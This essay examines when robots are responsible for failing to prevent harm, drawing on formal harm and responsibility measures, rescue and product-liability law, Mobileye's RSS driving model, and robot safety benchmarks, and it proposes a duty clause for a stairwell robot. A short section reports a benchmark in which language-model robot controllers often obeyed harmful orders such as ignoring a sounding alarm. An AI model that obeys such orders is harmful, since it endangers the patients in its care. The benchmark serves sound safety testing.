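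Suppose the stairwell robot stays silent and the woman falls. Let U be 1 if she is safe and 0 if she falls. If the default action is silence, the robot's action matches the default, so the harm is 0. If the default is to shout, and a shout works 60 per cent of the time, the harm is 0.6. If she is deaf, the harm is 0 with either default. The formula therefore already accounts for whether the robot could have helped, but whoever uses it must decide whether the robot had a duty to shout when choosing the default.

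For Richens and colleagues, whether an omission counts as harm depends on the default action it is compared with. In their version of a standard example, Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop clerk harms him by withholding clubs he has paid for. A bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated does no harm either, though they add that his failure may still be morally reprehensible. They give no general method for choosing the default. A manufacturer could therefore make any omission count as harmless by naming inaction as the default, so a figure for the harm done by an omission means little unless the default is reported with it.

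In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one. Failing to give someone golf clubs is harmless when they had no reason to expect any. If a professional golfer has bought his caddie a set every season, the default rises and withholding a set becomes a harm. They apply the same reasoning to tips, which waiters can expect in the United States but not in much of Europe.

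Beckers and colleagues' main example is an autonomous car that fails to alert its driver, Bob. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its design assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the only options were the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that he could have swerved round the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If an alert was an option and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this. In their analysis, the disagreement is about which actions belong on the list of the car's options, and a test of a robot's influence can also go wrong if that list is wrong.

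The two definitions give different answers when several agents fail to help. Suppose a delivery robot was passing the stairwell and could also have shouted. The woman's default is not to fall, so under the second definition both robots harmed her. Under the first, an investigator can set the default to "shout" for the robot assigned to the stairs and "carry on" for the delivery robot, so that only the assigned robot harmed her. Richens and colleagues raise this objection to the second definition with a case in which Alice's golf clubs would, unknown to her, have scared off a robber. A defender of the second definition could let the default level vary with whose conduct is under review, but it would then serve the same purpose as a default action.

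They also describe an officer on a riverbank who sees one of his soldiers drowning. The officer has a responsibility to help if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. To decide what caused the death, Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to stay fixed, including the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. With that fact fixed, the soldier lives if the officer swims out, so on their account staying on the bank harmed him, even though no rescue could have succeeded. It also counts as strict harm, since the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had gone in. Richens and colleagues find no harm, because they compare the death with what would really have followed a rescue attempt, and the soldier would have died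 then too.

Beckers and colleagues have a good reason for holding facts fixed. In an example they take from the literature, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so a plain comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by leaving some causal paths out of the comparison, but Beckers and colleagues fairly object that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths. But when we ask whether a powerless rescuer failed somebody, the plain comparison gives the better answer, because holding facts fixed can treat the rescuer as having a power it never had.

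### Three robots that stood by

Suppose a beam has pinned a man to the ground, and three robots stand by until he dies. Each can say that the others did nothing either. To score such cases, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. An agent that is not a cause scores 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

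The table applies the formula to the robots, assuming that all three are in working order.

| Robots needed to lift the beam | Other robots that would have to act (k) | Score of each robot | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| More than three | No change is enough | 0 | 0 |

The three robots' scores can add up to anything from 0 to 3, so they are not shares of blame, which would always add up to the same total. If one robot could have lifted the beam, a hundred idle robots would score 1 each, because the presence of other idle robots would not lower any robot's score. In a successful rescue, extra helpers do lower each robot's score. If all three robots had lifted a beam that needed only one, each would score 1/3 for saving the man, because his life would have depended on that robot only if the other two had stood still.

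The score also omits most of what matters to blame. A robot assigned to protect the man gets the same score as one that was delivering post. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and say that a moral judgement would need both.

The person building the model may have to add even the ability condition by hand. Suppose that it takes two robots to move the beam and that two of the three have flat batteries. If we simply count changes, the working robot scores 1/2, because it could have moved the beam with help from one other robot. But neither of the others could have helped. Chockler and Halpern mention a refinement in which the modeler rules out unreasonable situations. If robots with flat batteries cannot move in the model, the working robot scores 0.

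They measure blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility, weighted by probability, over all the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted. To take invented figures, suppose a robot thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it could lift the beam alone, a 30 per cent chance that two robots would be needed, and a 20 per cent chance that the beam was too heavy for all three. Its degree of blame for standing by is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. If the beam was too heavy, its degree of responsibility is 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) contains a more extreme case, in which a member of a firing squad wrongly believes that he has the only live bullet. Given his beliefs, his degree of blame is 1, although he did not cause the death.

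The calculation can also use what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if calculated from the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The same difference arises for a robot with a badly calibrated hazard detector.

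Some evidence suggests that people think this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was a better predictor of how participants assigned responsibility than either a simple test of whether each player made the difference or a measure of how far off each player's count was. But miscounting triangles is very different from watching a man die, and the result concerns how people judge, which may not be how they ought to.

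### The swimmer and the sharks

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza devised a case that tests whether inability always excuses an omission. John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. He believes he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. The child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks were swimming between them and would have stopped him from reaching the child.

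Fischer and Ravizza conclude that John is not morally responsible for failing to save the child, because the sharks made a rescue impossible. He may still be responsible for failing to try, since the sharks had no part in his decision to keep walking. This seems right, and it distinguishes two failures that a phrase such as "he let the child drown" combines.

If John had known about the sharks, staying ashore and calling the coastguard would have been sensible. An agent's decision not to attempt a rescue is therefore excused by evidence it had at the time that it couldn't succeed. An obstacle discovered afterwards excuses the failure to prevent the harm, but not the decision not to try. If the agent caused its own inability, as when a robot lets its battery run flat, the fault lies in its earlier failure to stay able to help.

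The difference between making a bad decision and causing harm matters when investigators read a robot's records. Suppose a robot ignores a cry for help because its software has ranked a delivery higher, and it later turns out that the door to the room was jammed. Because of the jammed door, the robot's choice did not cause a death. The ranking is still unacceptable, because it could lead to one when the robot is able to get in.

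A critic could object that this makes responsibility depend on luck. Suppose a second walker makes the same lazy choice as John, but on a beach without sharks. He is responsible for failing to save a child and John is not, though neither man is better than the other. People who think luck should not affect blame will want to blame both men equally for what they decided. The objection is less troubling for machines. If two robots have the same fault, engineers should repair them in the same way, but a court deciding on compensation has reason to consider whether a working robot would have saved anyone.

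### How people judge a robot that does nothing

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues ran some of the earliest experiments on blaming robots for inaction. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), they gave participants a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. A repairman, or in some versions a repair robot, can switch it to a side track, where it would kill one person. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people more strongly expected the robot than the man to switch the train. They also blamed the robot more than the man for leaving the train on its course.

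Malle and colleagues returned to the subject ten years later in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), with 13 studies and 7,670 participants, including people in Japan as well as the United States. This time, participants held humans and robots to broadly similar norms, so the earlier difference in expectations mostly disappeared. They still blamed humans less than robots, but only for inaction, which meant refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

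One possible explanation is that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a machine in the same position. Malle and colleagues found only mixed evidence for this. Some participants may also have been blaming whoever built the robot, since a robot that does nothing has usually followed its program, whereas a person can freeze in horror.

The project is large enough that the difference in blame is unlikely to be a fluke. It is less informative about rescue in general, because every scenario is a dilemma in which intervening kills somebody, unlike shouting a warning to someone at a stairwell. The robots in these stories were also able to act, so the studies do not show whether people would excuse a robot that could not. Earlier surveys found that people are reluctant to blame helpless people, but this may or may not extend to machines.

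### When blame has nowhere to go

Blaming the robot achieves little, because it cannot pay compensation or feel ashamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes the people behind it cannot be held responsible either. On the traditional view, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that nobody could have predicted. No one then meets the conditions for responsibility, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

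The gap in responsibility is easiest to see when a robot stops doing something it used to do. Suppose a stairwell robot learns that people in headphones rarely respond to its warnings, and gradually stops warning them. No programmer wrote that rule, and no manager approved it. Then a woman whose headphones are switched off, and who could have heard a warning, walks past the robot and falls.

Even here, people controlled a good deal. The maker chose to let the robot keep learning its safety behaviour in use, and could have frozen that part of the software. The building's manager could have tested the robot each month with an actor in headphones. People can know that an untested learning machine may fail without predicting the particular failure, just as a dog's owner can know that it may bite without predicting whom. So someone is usually at fault when the risk was foreseeable and easy to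 reduce. This argument does not identify who is responsible when everyone took proper care and the robot still learned the wrong thing.

Other critics dispute the idea of a single gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility for preventing future harm. These distinctions are useful after a failed rescue. If everyone took care, perhaps nobody is culpable for the woman's fall, but the maker can still owe her an explanation, the building's manager can owe the public an account, and somebody still has to fix the robot.

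When a robot can't help, responsibility passes to whoever had the last good chance to make it able to, and the reason it couldn't help usually shows who that was. If the battery was flat, the operator is responsible for not charging it. If the robot had no loudspeaker, the maker is responsible, or the buyer who chose a cheaper model knowing what it lacked. If the manager assigned the robot three stairwells after it had reported that it could watch only two, the manager is responsible. If no affordable robot could have reached the person in danger in time, there may be no one to blame.

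### Duties to rescue in law

Human bystanders' legal duty to rescue varies widely between countries. Under the common law in England and most of the United States, a stranger has no general duty to rescue anyone. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the operator of a strip mine urged a man to jump into a water-filled trench. The man jumped, and the operator did nothing as he drowned. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the operator had no legal duty to rescue him. Exceptions apply to people with a particular connection to the victim or the danger, such as parents, lifeguards on duty and those who created the danger by their own fault. A few American states impose a broader duty. Vermont, for example, can fine people who fail to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger, but by no more than $100.

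Many civil-law countries make failure to rescue a crime. In France, the penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000 in ordinary cases. French law requires people to act or call for help only when they can do so without risk to themselves or others. In Germany, the penalty is up to one year in prison or a fine. The German law applies when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the person, in particular when helping would not put them in considerable danger or make them neglect other important duties.

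Unlike Asimov's inaction clause, both of these laws require help only when it is possible and not too dangerous, and French law lets a person fulfil the duty with a telephone call. The common law uses something closer to an assigned range, since it places duties on lifeguards and parents but not on passers-by. This model suits most robots better because people buy them for particular jobs, though the French approach is better when a robot could easily warn someone just outside its range.

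These laws don't bind a robot, because it is not a legal person, but they can bind a person who watches through its camera. In France, a remote operator who sees someone collapse and disconnects without calling an ambulance may commit a crime. In most of the United States, the operator's liability would depend on whether they had already taken on responsibility for that person.

### A missing safety function as a defect

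An injured person can seek compensation under product liability law even if nobody had a duty to rescue them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older robots.

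Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late in preparing. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that no draft law had appeared. The delay matters because victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company until their country has adopted it.

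The European Commission had also planned to supplement the directive with a separate law on liability for AI, but it withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which left other claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, it is still unclear whether software counts as a product for liability purposes. In October 2026, the Law Commission opened a consultation on changing this, and it expects to report in late 2027 (Legal 500, 2026, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*).

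A missing safety function can be a defect under the directive. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and for a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" these include any failure to fulfil that purpose. A robot sold to stop people falling downstairs fits this description, so its failure to warn someone counts towards a finding that it is defective. A robot vacuum cleaner does not fit it, and its owner could hardly expect a warning. Courts also consider how the maker presents the product, so a company can widen its liability by advertising a cleaning robot as a guardian for elderly parents.

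A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a robot without a loudspeaker does not become defective when a rival adds one. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though some countries restrict this defence. But it cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a lack of safety updates within its control. Another party's failure to act also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the robot was defective and the caretaker had left the stairwell open, the manufacturer can still owe the woman full compensation, and may then try to recover part of it from the caretaker.

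The claimant would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. Causation is difficult to prove when the robot's fault was that it did nothing. The directive helps her by requiring courts to presume causation if the robot was defective and the injury is of a kind typical of that defect, such as a fall when a robot fails to warn of stairs. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that she could not have heard a warning and would have fallen anyway.

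## Writing the duty for real machines

A court deciding whether a robot was defective needs to know what the robot was supposed to do. Engineers have been trying to write this down since at least 1994. Their specifications differ most in what they require of a machine that has little or no control over a danger.

### A planner that may not delete files

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, turned part of Asimov's First Law into conditions that planning software can check. In their main example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

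To prevent this, they define a condition called dont-disturb(C), which forbids a plan to make C false at any step. For the files, C is "f is on tape, or f still exists as a file". Formally, for every step j of the plan,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after j actions, and θ fills in a particular file. Suppose the planner considers deleting a paper that has no backup. It finds that the deletion would make C false, so it must either copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If there is no other way, it must refuse the order.

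A weaker condition, restore(C), allows C to become false temporarily if it is true again at the end. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail to search it must compress it again afterwards. A direct order overrides restore but not dont-disturb.

Neither condition requires the agent to fix anything it did not disturb. If a private file is already open to everyone, the agent may leave it open. Dont-disturb conditions therefore never contradict each other, since an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and is the only cause of change. In such a world an inaction clause would be pointless, because no harm could happen unless the agent caused it.

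Near the end of the paper, they take up the other half of the Law and call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a person from harming herself. A primitive example is the message asking whether you really want to delete all your files. They suggest adding a label to their conditions to specify whose acts the agent should guard against, such as its own, one user's or everyone's. This early proposal resembles an assigned range, except that it lists who might cause harm rather than the dangers.

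Weld and Etzioni raise several objections to their own suggestion. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away work that someone has not finished. Users would probably find the agent extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. Looking on a fixed schedule deals with the last problem, but the other two also apply to a robot that keeps warning people about stairs they have already seen.

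### Laws for the people who deploy robots

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed three alternative laws. Under the first, nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand control over smoothly to someone else.

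Murphy and Woods object that Asimov makes the robot responsible for safety, although in law a robot is a product and its owner or maker is liable. They also deny that designers can excuse a failure by calling it unpredictable. Nobody can foresee exactly when a robot will lose its radio link, but some robots almost certainly will. When they wrote, many robots still had no built-in response to a lost signal, such as returning to base.

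None of these laws requires a robot to rescue anyone. However, the third is more useful than Asimov's Laws when a robot is losing control, because it addresses who will take over. A stairwell robot whose camera is failing should pass the job to a person before stopping. The first law is weak because it depends on what the standards contain. If no standard requires a warning, a robot that silently watches someone fall may still comply with that law.

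### A safe distance that keeps a car able to stop

Driving has the most detailed specification of this duty. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The paper begins with a car in the middle of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against ever being in this position would stop it from driving at all. RSS therefore requires the car never to cause a crash, but does not require it to avoid every crash.

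An early version of the paper had four rules about following distance, cutting in, right of way and places where the car cannot see. A later version added a duty to prevent accidents, which requires the car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about following distance assumes the worst that the car in front may reasonably do. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

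or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time and must then brake by at least b. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

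d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. At that distance, the rear car can avoid a collision if it brakes as hard as the formula assumes. If it follows at 30 metres and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car, braking at 4, will hit it at about 9 metres per second.

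The safe-distance formula therefore expresses a duty to stay able to brake in time. The rear car breaches this duty when it closes the gap to 30 metres and fails to drop back, even if the front car never brakes. An inspector can find the breach in the car's records without waiting for a crash. If there is a crash, a driver who was too close cannot plead that ordinary braking could no longer have prevented it.

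### What the car must do about other people's mistakes

RSS also defines when a car has to make up for someone else's bad driving. This extra duty applies if the situation is dangerous, the other car has failed to respond properly, and a "legal evasive manoeuvre" exists. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision if the other car carries on as it is, and must return the car to a safe situation. It must also stay within set limits on acceleration, without breaching the car's ordinary duties to other road users. Because the extra duty applies only when such a manoeuvre exists, the definition contains an ability condition.

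Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that the car must veer into the next lane to avoid an object, even across a lane line, if this would not cause a different collision. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* words the rule more narrowly and covers only crashes the car can "safely and legally" avoid. "Legally" here means legal under the model, which may differ from traffic law. On a road with a solid line, a car that followed the narrower wording literally might stay in its lane and hit the object. The broader wording fits the original paper's definition better, because that definition does not mention lane markings.

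Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their rules so that a car's duties to different cars would not conflict. They rejected a rule requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, because the car in front might be braking at the same moment. Without that rule, a car can work out a separate limit on its acceleration for each of the other cars and obey the strictest. Evasive manoeuvres must stay within these limits, so the duty to prevent a crash never overrides the duty not to cause one, a ranking that Asimov reached only in his later novels.

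The model is less satisfactory when the car can soften a crash but not avoid it. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second cuts in 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and there is no free lane. If the car behind responds after half a second and brakes equally hard, it will still hit the other car, but at about 12 metres per second instead of 20, with roughly 65 per cent less kinetic energy. The extra duty does not apply, because no manoeuvre would avoid the collision. On a strict reading, the ordinary duty does not require braking either, because the danger came from the side, and in that case the definitions limit only the rear car's sideways movement.

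Any sensible manufacturer would make the car brake even without a rule requiring it, but a formal specification should not depend on that. A test based on expected harm would require the car to brake. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligation because no one can derive the logical consequences of the RSS rules in their published form. When rules are written in prose, it is easy to overlook a consequence such as the missing duty to brake.

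Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* also rules out avoiding one accident by causing another that is presumably less severe. For example, the car may not scrape a parked van to avoid hitting a child. This means engineers don't have to program a choice of victims, but the rule is hard to defend when the second accident would only damage an empty van.

### Brakes, ice and unknown cars

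The most thorough criticism of RSS came partly from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the values in the formula are unknown in practice. The car in front may have better tyres than usual, and the following car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Hills and bends change how hard either car can brake. The table shows how much these factors change the safe distance in the example.

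| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 45 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 65 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 | 96 m |

If a designer assumes the worst about every condition, the car will leave enormous gaps on a dry road in case of ice, and nobody will want to use it. Under milder assumptions, the safety guarantee will sometimes fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the assumed values.

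A car can also lose the ability to stop in time when conditions change, without any fault in its driving. If it is following another vehicle at 41 metres and drives onto a wet patch that halves its braking, it needs a gap of 96 metres. It may be at fault, though, if it could have detected the patch in advance.

Koopman and colleagues also found a mathematical gap. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision before they stop. If the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, with the other figures unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 1.9 metres on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so it needs at least that much room. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, and Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for the other case.

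To deal with uncertainty, they divide driving into many small sets of conditions, such as a dry level road or an icy hill, and prove the car safe within each. The car may still fail to recognise which conditions it is in. A stairwell robot could do the same with dry floors, wet floors and crowds, and assume the worse case whenever it cannot tell.

### Stopping is not always safe

An automated vehicle that can no longer drive properly is usually required to reach a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip.

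A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, says that countries approved identical rules under two separate agreements, one of which includes the United States, Canada and China. The secretary of the working party behind the proposal told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, says they would take effect in roughly one month, but AFP's date is more credible because it comes from the secretary.

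The rules require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data. According to WAM, automated driving must also be at least as good as that of a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the fallback requirements among the parts negotiators were still amending before the vote.

Robots that work indoors come under other rules. ISO 13482, a 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, relies heavily on protective stops, and ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more generally. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position.

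These rules mainly concern the risks a machine creates. Stopping is a good fallback for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a robot guarding a stairwell leaves the stairs unprotected if it stops.

Even a driverless car can do harm while trying to reach a safe place to stop. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had misclassified the collision and used a fallback meant for a different kind of accident. A fallback duty needs its own check for people in danger, because the machine may be least reliable when it needs the fallback.

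### Rules in ordinary language

A language model can take its rules in plain English, so engineers don't have to define every danger in advance. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write such rules for robots from edited photographs and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with people's judgements in 84.3 per cent of cases, more than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically amending another generated constitution to add nuance raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. These percentages measure how well a model judges instructions and don't show how often a robot prevents an injury.

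One generated rule requires the robot to "identify and address potential hazards", particularly fire and electricity. Much like Asimov's, this duty to prevent harm does not depend on what the robot is able to do and is not limited to an assigned range. In the accompanying example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags this as a violation of the rule and proposes turning the stove off first. The rule works well here because the robot is next to the stove and the stove is part of its job, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do about a stove in the flat next door.

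Companies that make general-purpose AI models mostly restrict what the model itself does. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, but these limits do not require Claude to stop other people from making such weapons. Claude can therefore respect every limit at once by refusing.

Claude's constitution does include a small duty to prevent harm. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business deploying it objects. OpenAI's 2025 specification likewise consists mainly of limits on the model's own conduct, but it requires the model to steer people who may harm themselves towards help. These duties are easy to fulfil because a chatbot can always include a telephone number in its reply. They would not carry over unchanged to a robot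 that can also act physically.

### Tests of robots that obey, and robots that fail to notice

Robot safety benchmarks seldom test whether a robot helps when nobody has mentioned the danger. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, for example, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions in a simulated patient room. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4 per cent of responses. The median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight models.

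One of the nine categories of instruction concerns delay in an emergency. In a typical example, the user tells the robot to ignore a sounding alarm. Models refused such orders less often than openly destructive ones, such as pulling the alarm off the wall. This is worrying because an order to wait can be just as deadly and sounds much more reasonable.

However, the test measures obedience. The user points out the alarm to the robot, and the scoring guide gives the best mark to a clear refusal with an ethical justification. A robot that refused to ignore the alarm but then did nothing could apparently get full marks. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction into a harmless one to find models that refuse too much, but these versions only require the robot to do what it is asked.

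The ASIMOV benchmark by Sermanet and colleagues also includes omissions. In one item, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway, and the model must judge whether leaving without putting up a warning sign is undesirable. The question again states the omission. Even with the later ASIMOV-2.0 videos, the model is told to look for an injury.

A better test would keep the patient room and change the order. The user asks the robot to bring patient B a glass of water, and the alarm sounds on the way. The robot passes if it responds to the alarm unprompted. In a second version, the alarm sounds behind a locked door, and the robot passes if it calls a nurse. A robot that only followed orders would fail both versions. In a third, a nurse is already dealing with the alarm, and the robot should deliver the water, so a robot that rushed towards every alarm would fail.

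### A clause for the stairwell robot

The following clause shows how a duty to prevent harm could be written for one robot in one building. The figures are invented, and several come from the earlier examples.

1. The robot must protect people from falling down an open stairwell.
2. It is responsible for stairwells A and B while it is on duty. It must look at each of them at least once every 3 seconds, keep enough charge for two rescues and the trip back to its charger, and test its camera, lights and loudspeaker every morning. If it happens to notice another serious danger, it must help if it can do so without leaving the stairwells unwatched.
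3. It must act when its sensor data, competently analysed, show that the benefit of an action exceeds its cost. For a spoken warning, this means a probability of danger above 0.05. For holding someone back, it means a probability above 0.33.
4. The duty applies if any permitted action or combination of actions would make a fall less likely or less severe. The robot may conclude that it cannot help only after considering all of them, including speech and calls. Someone's assurance that it is powerless does not count if its own sensors show otherwise. If it can help only one of two people, it must choose one and carry the rescue through, unless that person becomes safe or out of reach.
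5. The robot may speak, flash its lights, move into view and call for help. It may hold someone back only if they have ignored a warning or there is no time to give one. It may not lock doors, confine people or obtain access to more of the building.
6. It must count harm to everyone its action could affect. If a fall is more likely than not, it must accept up to €20,000 of damage to property, including itself.
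7. If it cannot prevent a fall, it must carry out whichever fallback duties it can, and it may not return to other work until a person has taken over. If it can no longer watch the stairs, it must announce this and ask for a replacement before it stops. A separate device must alert the building's manager if the robot fails without warning.
8. It must record what its sensors detected, which actions it considered, what it expected each to achieve and what it did. The manager must keep a list of who set the figures in this clause and when.

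The fourth item is broader than the evasive duty in RSS because it also covers actions that only soften a fall. The fifth works like a dont-disturb condition because it rules out locking people in, even to rescue someone. Occasionally someone will suffer an injury that a locked door would have prevented, and the people who use the building should know that before they accept the clause.

Some conflicts remain. While the robot is holding a woman back at stairwell A, it cannot look at stairwell B every 3 seconds. A sensible exception would suspend the schedule for B during the rescue and require the robot to announce that B is unwatched. The threshold of 0.05 may also be wrong. If people start ignoring the warnings, the manager should raise the threshold, and item 8 then shows which threshold applied on the day of an accident.

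### Cases that separate inability from neglect

An engineer who tests this robot by counting falls will learn little about whether it does its duty, because the woman falls in every case in the table except the last.

| What happened | Could the robot have helped at that moment? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| It shouts and flashes its lights, but she is deaf and looking at her phone | No | No breach, if it then calls for help |
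| It assumes that she is deaf and keeps quiet, though she could have heard | Yes | Neglect |
| Its loudspeaker passed the morning test but fails as it starts to shout, and she does not see its lights | No | No breach, if it then calls for help |
| Its loudspeaker failed a week ago and it told nobody | No | Neglect of its duty to stay able |
| She runs into view and falls between two looks that were on schedule | No | No breach, but the schedule may need changing |
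| It skipped the look that would have shown her in time | No | Neglect of its duty to look |
| A caretaker says that the stairs are closed, though its camera shows them open | Yes | Neglect |
| It keeps quiet to finish a delivery, and it later turns out that no warning could have reached her | No | Neglect, but it did not cause the fall |
| It keeps quiet, and she happens to look up and stop | Yes | Neglect, though nobody is hurt |

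Engineers can test most of these cases with a dummy on a rail or with an actor at a stairwell that has a hidden barrier. They should test them in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether the loudspeaker failed this minute or last week. A robot that behaves identically in both cases does not implement the duty to stay able, because it should have reported the older fault days earlier.

A test also needs enough runs. A robot that neglects its duty once in 100 runs on average has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, and about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that nobody can prove a car safe by driving it around. To show that fatal accidents happen less than once in a billion hours, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and it would have to start again after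 every change to the software. A stairwell robot is much easier to test, because engineers can stage the danger instead of waiting for it. At a minute each, 300 runs take five hours, so the maker can repeat them after each update.

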